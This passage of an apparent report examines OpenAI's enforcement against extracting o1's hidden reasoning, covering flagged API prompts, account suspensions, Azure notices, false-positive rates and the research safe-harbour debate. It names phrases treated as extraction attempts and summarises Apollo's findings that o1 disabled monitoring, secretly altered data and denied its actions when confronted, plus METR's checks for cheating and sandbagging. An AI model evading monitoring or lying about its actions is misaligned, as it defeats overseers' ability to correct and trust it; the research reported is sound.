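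OpenAI's policies on security flaws are friendlier in tone, but they mostly concern conventional software. In its coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and encourages responsible research. Its CVE assignment policy, which covers the catalogue numbers for publicly known software flaws, excludes jailbreaks and policy bypasses and directs people to separate channels for AI safety issues.

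One of those channels covers hidden reasoning directly. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, it included model outputs "that return proprietary information related to reasoning". Someone who came across such a leak by accident could report it and hope for a reward. The same announcement puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a leak produced with one would be of a kind OpenAI had listed but obtained by a method it had excluded.

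The word "proprietary" also supports the view that OpenAI was protecting a commercial secret at least as much as keeping unsafe text from users. In the bounty announcement, OpenAI grouped leaked reasoning with its other confidential business information and separately listed risks such as an agent performing a harmful action. It did not explain there how a researcher could look for such leaks without breaking its ban on circumventing safeguards. It also offered no explicit safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith under stated rules.

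## Blocked prompts and suspended accounts in the API and on Azure

Enforcement could do more harm to developers who had built o1 into their own software than to ChatGPT subscribers, who could still choose another model if they lost access to o1. A rejected prompt could break a feature while a customer was using it, and a deactivated account could disable everything the developer ran on OpenAI's models.

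### From request to refusal

When OpenAI flags a prompt sent through the API, the developer's software receives an error instead of an answer. The error contains HTTP status code 400 (a faulty request), the error code "invalid_prompt" and a short message. Users quoted the message in *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, a long thread on OpenAI's developer forum named after it. In the message, OpenAI invited users to try a different prompt and linked to its advice on prompting reasoning models.

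The link led to the developer guide's tips for getting better answers, not to the Usage Policies. One developer in the forum thread *O1 (mini & preview) API* mistook a tip about including only relevant context for the rule they had broken. They could not shorten their very complex prompt because they wanted o1 to check it for consistency, and they asked whether there was any solution besides moving to a competitor's model.

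The clearest public confirmation of what the message meant came a year after o1's launch from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform. *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503* (Powell, 2025), a customer's question on Microsoft's support forum, quotes a notice that reproduces the message and labels it a "chain-of-thought distillation violation". The notice gives a different message for biosecurity violations but the same "invalid_prompt" code, so a developer who logged only the code could not tell which rule was at issue.

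As with the flags in ChatGPT, it is unclear whether OpenAI checked API prompts before o1 started reasoning or while it was reasoning. The message identifies the prompt as the problem, which suggests a check on the input. One forum user suspected, without evidence, that o1's reasoning was triggering the blocks. In the user's hypothetical example, o1 is asked to summarise a newspaper article and reasons about copyright, which a monitor then wrongly flags as a violation.

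A case from March 2025 gives the idea some support. Bentley (2025), in *Databricks AI_QUERY fails with certain OpenAI models*, described asking o1-mini for the capital of the United Kingdom through Azure Databricks, a data-analysis platform. The question only sometimes produced the policy error. A check that reads only the prompt would normally give the same result for the same prompt, whereas o1's reasoning varies from one run to the next. But it is hard to imagine what reasoning about London would look like a violation. Bentley also had trouble with a second OpenAI model, which does no reasoning, so a technical fault seems at least as likely.

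It is also unclear whether OpenAI charged for refused requests. One forum user assumed it did, writing of "reasoning you pay for", but nobody in the thread supported this with a bill. The error records users posted don't settle the question because they contain no token counts.

OpenAI has partly documented what happens after repeated flags. On a help page about deactivated accounts, it mentions that a warning can come with a deadline. It gives more detail in *Safety checks*, a developer guide introduced with GPT-5, where it explains that it sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

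That guide covers dangerous biology and chemistry, and it came out well after the first complaints about o1. No comparable public procedure for reasoning extraction is known. In late 2024, developers inferred that each "invalid_prompt" error might count as a strike against them, so some stopped testing prompts.

### Harmless prompts

The long forum thread seems to have started in December 2024, since early participants mention o1-pro, which OpenAI launched that month. A late post mentions o3, so the thread ran until at least the end of January 2025. The first user reported that o1-mini rejected a prompt that worked on GPT-4o and on a friend's o1-mini.

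A second user had copied a prompt from OpenAI's documentation. It asks for a Python program that looks up answers in a database, and ends with "Only supply your reasoning at the beginning and end, not throughout the code." Another participant pointed to "supply your reasoning" as the likely trigger and said it might as well be a banned phrase. OpenAI's error message linked to the page containing this example, so a developer who followed the link for help could have copied a prompt that got them flagged again.

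The participant who blamed the phrase then ran the same prompt on o1-mini in ChatGPT and got a 1,611-token response with no flag. ChatGPT and the API may have had different filters, which limits the comparison, but the result fits the first user's report that a friend could run a prompt that they could not.

For some accounts, the wording of the prompt made no difference. The user with the documentation prompt got the same error for "hello". In *O1 model error and no support from openai*, another developer posted a complete rejected request to o1-mini, which contained only that word. According to this developer, OpenAI's support staff eventually admitted that the problem was on their side and then stopped replying. Someone in the thread found that a new account worked normally.

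There were probably two problems. OpenAI's screening for requests for the hidden reasoning caught some innocent prompts, and OpenAI was rejecting every prompt from some accounts. The first problem may have led to the second, if OpenAI restricted accounts after a certain number of flags, but a technical fault would also explain the rejected greetings. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records a later fault of this kind, which lasted about an hour and a half on 29 July 2026. OpenAI did not give a cause. The incident came a few weeks after the start of a campaign to extract its models' reasoning, which OpenAI described in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, so a hastily tightened filter is one of several possible causes.

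Many of the complaints came from programmers. In *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a user reported that OpenAI rejected prompts containing about 400 lines or more of non-sensitive code. After a rejection, the prompt would almost certainly fail again even if the user cut it to about two lines. Length alone cannot explain the repeated rejections. Perhaps the remaining lines contained the trigger, or perhaps one flag made the next more likely.

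The most precisely dated case is in *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy*, where the rejected prompt is timestamped 18 January 2025. The user was working with Roo Cline, a coding assistant that sends requests to a model on the programmer's behalf, and wanted o1 to add a feature for editing and deleting conversations to a chat program. The user wrote three sentences, to which Roo Cline added the time, its current mode and a list of the project's files, truncated for length.

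Coding assistants usually send their own standing instructions along with the user's prompt, and the user did not post these. This is a guess, but if Roo Cline's instructions told the model to write out its thinking before acting, they would have resembled an extraction attempt. The user protested, "I'm not asking about any of its internal reasoning." That could have been true of the three sentences the user typed, even if the instructions sent with them did ask for reasoning.

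Developers also had no good way to test a prompt without sending it to o1 and risking another flag. OpenAI's help page about warnings recommends the Moderations endpoint, a service that checks text for problematic content. Late in *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, a user tried this with a prompt that o1-preview had rejected, and the service found nothing wrong. That is unsurprising if it was built to find harmful content, since asking for an explanation is not harmful in that sense.

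### Deactivated accounts

The user with the documentation prompt kept trying. OpenAI then disabled their API service and sent an email saying that the user or a colleague was using the API "in ways that violate our policies". The user said all this took about a day.

This user had also added a line, recommended in a forum post, telling o1 that the request was fine and that it should keep going. Another participant thought this line might have been the problem. It may well have made things worse, because people trying to talk a model out of its restrictions write similar things. An innocent developer who receives an unexplained refusal will tend to reword the prompt, resend it and insist that nothing is wrong, which an automated system could easily mistake for an attacker's persistence. OpenAI's own error message told people to try again with a different prompt.

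A second user in *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy* had used the API since GPT-3 and reported no trouble in three years. OpenAI deactivated the account shortly after this person started using the o1 models. Another customer expressed dismay and said they had spent over $10,000 on their account.

The timing suggests that o1 was involved, but it does not prove that requests about reasoning were the cause. The quoted part of the email names no policy, and neither user posted everything they had sent, so OpenAI may have had other grounds. Users who thought they had done nothing wrong could not find out from OpenAI what its grounds were.

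Users complained about support in all these threads. One waited nearly four days for a reply while locked out of both the API and the organisation's account settings, with a prepaid balance still in the account. Two support agents then sent stock answers, and the user moved on to a third. Another user received an email saying the problem had been solved, found that it had not, and switched to a different account. A developer with commercial customers asked the owner of a deactivated account whether it had ever been restored. The owner said it had, but that it "took weeks".

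Several users advised others to stop using o1 until OpenAI acknowledged the problem. This was sensible advice for anyone whose income depended on their account, but one user pointed out that a developer who stopped would not know when it was safe to start again.

### Microsoft's enforcement on Azure

Powell's question, posted on 26 September 2025, is the most informative case because the customer quoted Microsoft's notice at length. Microsoft had "throttled" the customer's resource, or limited its requests, and gave the customer 24 hours to fix the problem. According to the notice, Microsoft could go further and suspend the model deployments under the affected resource or under the customer's whole subscription.

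The stated rule is broader than the one OpenAI had in 2024. Microsoft told customers that its safeguards prevented "security exploits including output of raw CoT [chain of thought] and biosecurity content", and it prohibited evading them or trying to. A company that had asked a model to explain itself thus received a notice that listed its offence alongside biosecurity content.

Powell did not know what the company had done wrong. According to the post, its prompts had not changed recently, and the notice did not identify the one at fault. Powell asked which prompt it was and whether the company should switch models. If the prompts really were the same, something outside the company had probably changed, such as the classifier or the number of flags Microsoft tolerated. An increase in traffic could also have triggered the notice.

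A Microsoft moderator replied on 8 October, twelve days after the 24-hour notice, that the product team would restore the resource the next day. This implies that the company had been without normal service in the meantime. The team advised the customer to remove "think step by step", "explain your reasoning" and "show me your thought process" from its prompts, along with instructions to put thinking steps between tags. It also recommended monitoring for further violations and stopping such requests before they reached the model. The moderator did not specify in the published answer which of the company's prompts had been flagged.

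Support also suggested using an additional endpoint and removing technical details from the system instructions, though it is hard to see how either relates to the violation. The moderator proposed an alert that would capture each 400 error together with its prompt. This was probably the most useful suggestion, because it would show the company which prompts caused the errors, information Microsoft had not given it.

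Other customers had problems similar to Powell's. The moderator linked to another thread about a violation alert, and the customer in *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP* had received a similar message from Microsoft. That customer ran an internal GPT tool that showed staff the steps behind an answer. The customer wrote that this was essential in regulated work, where people need to know why a model reached a conclusion, and that they did not want the raw chain of thought. They had switched the feature off for the time being.

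Someone who apparently worked at Microsoft replied that the customer could display reasoning summaries but should not try to gain control of thoughts the model did not expose. The writer explained that Microsoft saw phrases such as "think step by step" as a way to reach the internal reasoning, and that these phrases were unnecessary now that summaries were available. This only partly solves the customer's problem. Microsoft warns in its documentation that a model may not produce a summary for every request, even when the developer has switched summaries on, so a company that must be able to explain every decision can't rely on them.

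The same documentation warns developers, beside the instructions for requesting summaries, that trying to extract raw reasoning by any other method may violate the Acceptable Use Policy and lead to throttling or suspension. OpenAI had not done this in 2024. But the page doesn't specify whether "explain your reasoning" counts as trying to extract raw reasoning, and Powell's company is unlikely to have guessed that it did.

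It is unclear whose classifier flagged these customers. Powell called the incident "an OpenAI violation", and the error message linked to OpenAI's website, so OpenAI's check may come with the model wherever it is sold. Microsoft also has its own system, described in *Abuse monitoring*, in which classifiers score individual prompts and outputs for harmful content and a second component uses the scores to look for recurring patterns. The page covers general abuse, but a similar two-stage design would explain why Microsoft acted against a whole resource without identifying a specific prompt.

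Automated blocks on Azure continued into 2026. Le (2026) complained in May that Microsoft had reported suspicious activity after a single run and that new deployments had been failing for days. A moderator attributed this to a temporary block by the platform's abuse detection. The exchange does not mention the chain of thought, so it is evidence only that a customer could still lose service without knowing why.

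### Why the classifiers flag innocent prompts

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent prompts if real violations are rare enough. Suppose developers send a million prompts, and 100 of them seek the raw chain of thought. A classifier that catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 violations and about 1,000 innocent prompts. These figures are hypothetical, since OpenAI has not published error rates for the filter it used on o1.

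| Type of prompt | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the raw chain of thought | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Anything else | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |

Fewer than one in eleven of the roughly 1,095 flagged prompts is a real attempt. Making the classifier catch all 100 attempts would barely change that proportion. Cutting its false positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 100 mistaken flags and 95 correct ones.

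The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common extraction attempts are. If 10,000 of the million prompts sought the reasoning, as might happen during an organised campaign, the original classifier would flag 9,500 of them and only 990 innocent prompts. On an ordinary day, when attempts are rarer, nine out of ten of its flags can be wrong.

Punishing only repeated flags protects innocent users who send few prompts. Someone who sends ten has about a 1% chance of even one false flag. But a business that sends 5,000 prompts a day should expect five false flags every day, and would soon exceed any limit based on a simple count.

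The larger difficulty is that false positives cluster within accounts. Developers typically write one set of instructions and attach it to every request. If those instructions include "explain your reasoning", a classifier triggered by the phrase may flag all 5,000 requests. The account then looks much like one used for distillation, with thousands of similar prompts that all ask for reasoning. Telling the two apart requires evidence of how the customer uses the answers, or of links to other accounts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats investigations of coordinated campaigns separately from the protection of individual requests.

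The suspect phrases were also common in prompts written for older models, so a developer who upgraded from GPT-4o to o1 by changing the model's name could unintentionally send one to o1. Similar wording can also be innocent, as in one of Microsoft's sample prompts for reasoning models: "What steps should I think about when writing my first Python API?"

A participant in *O1 (mini & preview) API* pointed out that OpenAI would hear complaints when a filter blocked something harmless, but nobody would report the violations it missed. The participant concluded that users would always see such systems as too aggressive, however well OpenAI trained them. That is a fair point, but the filter was still wrong to reject the prompt "hello".

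### Answering for other people's prompts

A developer may be flagged for text they didn't write, because part of each prompt often comes from someone else. If a customer using a bookshop's o1 chatbot types "show me your thought process" twenty times, OpenAI receives twenty suspicious requests from the bookshop's account. A developer in the thread *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy* asked whether this meant that any malicious user could get a developer's entire account suspended, and wanted guidance from OpenAI, but none appears in the thread.

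Another participant complained that OpenAI was treating organisations as if they were the end user. The bookshop could screen messages before passing them on, as Microsoft advised Powell's company to do. But it would then need a classifier to predict what a second classifier might flag, and the first would have false positives too. The bookshop would also refuse customers who had asked a reasonable question about a recommendation.

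OpenAI later introduced a partial solution in the guide that came with GPT-5. A developer can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that represents one end user without revealing their identity. OpenAI can then delay responses to that person while it runs further checks, or block that person without blocking the rest of the organisation. The identifiers are optional, and the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

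The scheme has two weaknesses for the bookshop. OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a customer it blocks by mistake stays blocked. The guide also describes these individual blocks only for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a developer who labels every user correctly still has no written assurance that OpenAI will block only the person who asked about the model's reasoning instead of suspending the account.

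## What the warnings meant for outside researchers and how they responded

Researchers who study language models can look a lot like the people OpenAI was trying to catch, because they send thousands of near-identical prompts, ask models to explain their answers and sometimes attack safeguards. Many also use one account for all their projects, so a suspension over one experiment could stop the others.

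### Which studies risked a flag

How much OpenAI's rule hindered researchers depended on what they wanted to find out. The last column of this table is an estimate based on the flags that users reported, because OpenAI has not published its criteria.

| Study design | What it can reveal | Need for the raw chain of thought | Risk of a flag on o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring answers alone | How often the model is right, and on which tasks | None | Low |
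| Asking the model to explain an answer | What users are likely to be told | None | Moderate |
| Comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour | Whether the stated reasons are the ones that changed the answer | Possible without it, but much weaker | Moderate, and repeated over many prompts |
| Red-teaming the hidden text | What the text contains and how well OpenAI protects it | Obtaining it is the aim | High |

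In the month of the warnings, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1 on PlanBench, a set of planning problems they had developed in 2022 (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). Researchers can check whether a plan works without asking the model how it arrived at it, so this kind of study carried little risk of drawing a warning. o1 did far better than earlier models but still fell far short of solving the whole benchmark.

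Scores like these don't explain why o1 fails. If it proposes a plan with an impossible step, it may have misunderstood the problem, or it may have found a good plan and written it out wrongly. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, had to rely on "what little has been revealed by OpenAI" to describe o1 as a language model combined with some form of approximate reasoning. The researchers were partly guessing at what kind of system they were testing.

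A tutoring company can test whether o1 explains algebra correctly by asking it to explain some. But the model writes that explanation after it has finished reasoning, and may leave out a guess or a mistake, as it did in the cipher example that OpenAI published. The request also resembles those that users said had triggered warnings.

Comparing explanations with behaviour is more ambitious. The clearest example is Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, which tested whether models admit to being influenced by a hint. The method has four steps:

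1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question, such as which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly answers "Mississippian".
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the professor's answer.
4. Have a second model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the professor changed the answer. Merely repeating the professor's opinion doesn't count.

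DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, while DeepSeek's comparable non-reasoning model did so in 7%. The rates for reasoning models from Google and Alibaba's Qwen team were 68% and 47%, and the best non-reasoning model reached 13%.

A researcher could carry out the first three steps on o1, since they require only answers. For the fourth, the researcher would have to ask o1 for an explanation and judge that instead. If the explanation didn't mention the professor, the researcher couldn't tell whether the raw chain of thought had. If it had, the developer could catch the influence by reading it, but otherwise nobody could. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two kinds of text directly, using open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible because anyone can download their parameters.

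Chua and Evans also added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt. The phrase is standard in such research, but Microsoft's support staff later told Powell's company to remove it from its prompts. A researcher who ran the same experiment on o1 might have put a suspect phrase into every request.

Of these designs, only red-teaming the hidden text directly tests OpenAI's protection of it. It could also show whether the raw text contains dangerous material that the answers leave out, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding it. But OpenAI's rule on safeguards covered this design more plainly than the others, so a researcher without an exemption could hardly call a warning a false positive.

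### The odds for a large study

Experiments on hints need many prompts. In Chua and Evans's study, hints made reasoning models switch answers roughly 10% to 30% of the time. At a rate of 20%, a researcher who wants 200 switched answers needs to ask 1,000 questions twice each, for a total of 2,000 prompts.

Suppose each harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of being flagged (an invented rate), independently of the others. A study with 2,000 such prompts would draw two flags on average, and its chance of at least one would be about 86% (1 − 0.999^2000). With 100 prompts, that chance would be only about 10%. With 2,000 prompts and an error rate of 0.01%, it would be about 18%.

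The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Prompts in a study usually share a template, so flags would cluster as they do for developers. A real study probably has a better chance of drawing no flags than the illustration suggests, but a much worse outcome if it draws any.

A single flag was not a suspension, and researchers could not judge how serious a flag was without knowing how many flags led to a warning or a ban.

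Researchers also faced more predictable obstacles. At ChatGPT's limit of 50 o1-preview messages a week, 2,000 prompts would have taken 40 weeks. The API was faster, but at launch OpenAI opened it only to developers who had already spent $1,000. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* gives o1's cost, not enforcement, as its reason for leaving out tasks that involved a large number of examples.

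### What the critics objected to

Figueroa, the Mozilla manager who received one of the first emails, complained that the warning hindered his safety research on o1, according to Ars Technica. His complaint deserves weight because he was describing his own work. But it concerned jailbreaking in general, so letting users read o1's reasoning would not have solved his problem.

Willison objected to OpenAI hiding the reasoning, which is a separate complaint from Figueroa's. He published it on 12 September, before anyone had reported a warning, and it would have applied even if OpenAI had never sent an email.

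The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published the most developed criticism of the warnings, *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* (2024), a week after the launch. It accepted that OpenAI could reasonably hide the raw chain of thought by default, since some users might find it disturbing, but argued that people who ask for the text should be able to take responsibility for reading it. At most, the group said, OpenAI might warn them about the content and have them sign a waiver.

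A waiver would deal with the risk that the text offends or upsets the person reading it. It wouldn't help with dangerous instructions, which can harm people who haven't signed the waiver. It also wouldn't protect OpenAI's competitive advantage, because a rival that wanted the reasoning for distillation would willingly sign.

The group also made a stronger argument, that o1 lacked adequate safety checks. It wrote that only OpenAI's internal safety team and outside evaluators could see the model's reasoning, and that neither could vouch for the model. It pointed out that many of the safety staff had left, although it put the share at "most" in one place and "half" in another.

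That conclusion goes too far, since OpenAI and its partners had run many tests that didn't require the raw text. But the Center for AI Policy was probably too generous to OpenAI in assuming that the outside evaluators could read the chain of thought, since at least one of them later could not.

OpenAI is not known to have publicly answered these critics. The best reply it could make is that a competitor can pose as a researcher, because collecting o1's reasoning to train a rival model would take much the same prompts as studying the model's honesty. Even a genuine researcher could help competitors by publishing the reasoning so that others could check the results.

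This is a good reason not to give raw reasoning in bulk to just anyone who claims to be an academic, but it hardly justifies warning someone whose study records only whether answers are right or wrong.

### What OpenAI let invited evaluators see

OpenAI could also reply that it let outsiders study o1 by agreement. It gave early access to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The strength of this reply depends on what those organisations could see.

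In the system card for the full version of o1, published on 5 December 2024, OpenAI wrote that Apollo "had no access to o1's internal chain-of-thought". Apollo instead used a simple prompting technique to get brief summaries of the reasoning from the model.

The restriction is awkward for Apollo because its experiments were about hidden motives. Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal, then let it find evidence that its developers or users wanted something else. When o1 was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. In a data-processing task, it secretly altered data to advance its goal in 19% of cases.

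The summaries were Apollo's main evidence of why o1 did these things, but they may be unreliable. When Apollo's staff confronted o1 about its actions, it denied them or made up false explanations in 99% of cases. A model that gives a false account when questioned may also give one when asked for a summary, and Apollo could not check the summaries against the raw text. The actions are much firmer evidence because Apollo could observe them.

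Apollo's work is also the clearest known example of outsiders asking o1 about its reasoning without any reported penalty. OpenAI published the results in its own safety report, so it evidently accepted the technique when an approved partner used it. An ordinary subscriber who tried to get such summaries might well have received a warning.

It is less clear whether Apollo saw o1-preview's raw chain of thought. In the September system card, OpenAI wrote that Apollo had examined the reasoning the model "provides in its chain of thought", which sounds as if Apollo had access to the raw text. But Apollo's prompt instructed the model to "Always reason out loud about your actions before taking them", and the card labels the quoted passages as the assistant's messages. Apollo may therefore have read only the reasoning that the model wrote in its visible output because the prompt asked for it. The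 December statement makes this more likely but doesn't prove it.

METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, so it had only six days with the version closest to release. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do, partly because small changes to the software around them produced large improvements. The Center for AI Policy attributed METR's uncertainty to a lack of time, which is plausible but leaves out this technical reason.

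OpenAI did not specify in the September card whether METR could read the raw chain of thought. In December, it acknowledged that METR did not know which formats o1 had learned for using tools, or other relevant details of its training. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including some in which the model used its tools incorrectly. Knowing the formats would have helped METR tell whether o1 couldn't do a task or had misunderstood how to use the tools.

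The US and UK AI safety institutes also had access to o1 before its release. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes tests that included software and AI development tasks. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its system card but left out the results.

OpenAI worked with the security company Gray Swan to put o1 in an online arena where people had permission to jailbreak it. Participants tried to make the model produce violent content, self-harm content or malicious code, and succeeded in 5% or 6% of attempts, depending on the category. The arena allowed the jailbreaking that Figueroa had received a warning for, but the hidden reasoning was not among the targets.

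By mid-2025, at least one outside evaluator had more access. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

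This is an improvement on what Apollo had for o1. It also supports the critics' view that the reasoning is valuable to outside testers, since METR could not have done the same review with answers alone. But OpenAI still decided who got access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies including OpenAI give it access and free tokens. An evaluator that depends on such access has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it never softens a finding.

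### The safe-harbour proposal

Researchers worried about account bans before o1 existed. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al.) called on AI companies to offer safe harbours to outside testers.

The 23 authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity, but described the case of an artist who had found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without explanation, and the artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

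They also reported indirect effects that colleagues had described to them. According to these colleagues, many researchers wait for somebody else to try a risky kind of study, then copy whatever that person did without being punished. Some pick milder attacks than the ones that most need testing. Others share their findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce. If so, one widely read post about a warning from OpenAI could influence many researchers who never received an email.

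Longpre and colleagues also noted that when a closed system blocks a request, outside researchers often can't tell whether a separate filter caught the prompt, the model refused or the website cut off the answer, so they don't know which safeguard they have tested. Users of o1 later ran into the same difficulty.

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The most relevant American laws are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits bypassing technical protection of copyrighted works. None of the reports about o1 mentions a lawsuit, so the legal part was less urgent for people who received the emails.

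Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts for good-faith research, and would reinstate any accounts it had penalised by mistake. To prevent favouritism, trusted organisations such as universities could decide who gets protected access, and would be responsible for any misuse linked to their access keys. A company unwilling to give up that much control could instead run a transparent appeals process with published criteria and deadlines.

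In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, avoid disrupting the service and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. Longpre and colleagues argued that the safe harbour would not protect malicious users, because anyone claiming it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules.

That argument works better for jailbreaks than for hidden reasoning. If someone gets a model to write malware and reports it, the company can examine the report and fix the fault. Someone who has collected 10,000 raw chains of thought can also submit a report, but could then train a model on those chains, and the company would have trouble proving it.

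One of the proposed rules might deal with this. Researchers must not intentionally access other people's confidential data, and if a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, report it and delete their copies. If OpenAI's hidden reasoning counts as confidential data, the safe harbour would protect someone who found a leak by accident, but not someone who wanted to collect 2,000 chains and study them. The proposal would have helped with mistaken flags and some red-teaming, but it might not have allowed the research that most needs the raw text.

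Another term, however, would have companies promise not to limit research "on the basis that it may be against the interests of our company". OpenAI was hiding the chain of thought partly for competitive reasons, so it would have found this promise hard to make.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of the safe harbour. The Federation of American Scientists noted in a policy memo that leading AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had kept that pledge. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, proponents of the safe harbour wrote that company policies still did not allow researchers to jailbreak systems such as ChatGPT, even to assess threats to national security.

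OpenAI adopted part of the idea. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It made the change before the paper came out in March 2024, so the protection was presumably in place when OpenAI sent the o1 emails. Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. Figueroa, who worked for Mozilla rather than a university, might have qualified under the first phrase but probably not the second.

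They also found evidence that OpenAI had an appeals process in early 2024, so the people who received emails that September could probably have appealed.

The table sets the main terms of the proposal against OpenAI's known position in late 2026.

| Proposed commitment | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| No legal action over good-faith research | Partly adopted in early 2024, with an unclear scope |
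| Waive usage rules for research that follows the disclosure policy | The Usage Policies have prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" since October 2025 |
| Independent review of requests for access | OpenAI approves specific partners case by case |
| No limits on research because it conflicts with the company's interests | No known commitment |
| A transparent appeals process | Users can appeal, but OpenAI sets no deadline for a decision |

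OpenAI dropped the research exception that its 2024 policy contained, moving away from the proposal on the rule that matters most to uninvited testers.

The evidence on other companies is older. In March 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, because researchers have little protection if a company can withdraw its promise at will.

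### Turning to models with visible reasoning

Researchers who wanted to read a model's reasoning got a much better option in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model. Anyone with enough computing power could run it, read its full raw chain of thought and repeat an experiment thousands of times without relying on an account that a company could close.

Chua and Evans were among the first to use R1. They name o1 alongside R1 as an example of a reasoning model, but tested R1, Alibaba's QwQ and a Google Gemini model instead. They don't cite OpenAI's restriction when they introduce their choice. The simplest explanation is that their method requires a readable chain of thought, which o1 didn't provide.

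The inclusion of Gemini supports this. Like the other two models, Gemini had readable reasoning, but it was a closed model that researchers could use only through Google, whose terms also prohibited jailbreaks. It would have been an odd choice for researchers afraid of losing an account. Chua and Evans also used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same study, so they were not avoiding OpenAI.

METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to test o1-preview before release, but it could examine DeepSeek-R1 without asking anyone. Its list of evaluations describes the o1-preview assessment as a partnership and the R1 assessment, published in March 2025, as having "No company involvement".

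The preference for downloadable models is older than o1. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues observed that much red-teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models, because researchers could test them on their own machines without risking an account. Researchers also favoured OpenAI's models because so many people used them, and Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement at the time as often lax. The o1 warnings may have surprised people partly for that reason.

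Researchers also continued to study closed models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested faithfulness across a wide range of open-weight reasoning models because earlier evaluations had concentrated almost entirely on proprietary models or on a single open family, usually DeepSeek's. By early 2026, researchers could choose from open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Two came from OpenAI, which wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it hoped they would help researchers study how to monitor reasoning.

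Results from open models do not necessarily apply to o1. In one test, Chua and Evans inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then asked the model to reconsider. QwQ acknowledged the influence of the planted answer 10% of the time, R1 6% and Gemini never. When a user said the answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", all the models' rates were close to zero. The rates varied so much between models and between hints that nobody could use R1's 59% on the professor test to predict how o1 would do.

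Researchers who switch to R1 can learn a great deal about reasoning models in general, but someone deciding whether to trust o1 with medical questions needs to know about o1 itself. This is the main drawback of switching. Longpre and colleagues noted that researchers prefer to test systems with millions of users because those systems pose the most immediate risks. o1 was popular enough to be worth testing, but researchers couldn't study its raw reasoning properly because OpenAI kept it hidden.

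### How much the warnings deterred research

There is little direct evidence that the warnings deterred researchers. Figueroa complained that the warning hindered his work, and some developers stopped testing prompts because they feared for their accounts. No known paper cites the warnings as the reason for its choice of model or method. o1's hidden text and high price shaped *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, but both would have been obstacles even if OpenAI had sent no emails.

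The lack of such papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who drop an idea for fear of a ban don't usually publish anything about it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own evidence. It came from people who had gone ahead with safety research and left out those who had been put off, so it probably understated the problem. On the other hand, they were campaigning for a change in policy, and their account of colleagues' fears came from informal conversations.

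Some people may also have had career reasons to keep quiet. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Longpre mentioned that researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. That concern would apply especially to OpenAI in late 2024, when it had just released a model that was widely discussed in the field.

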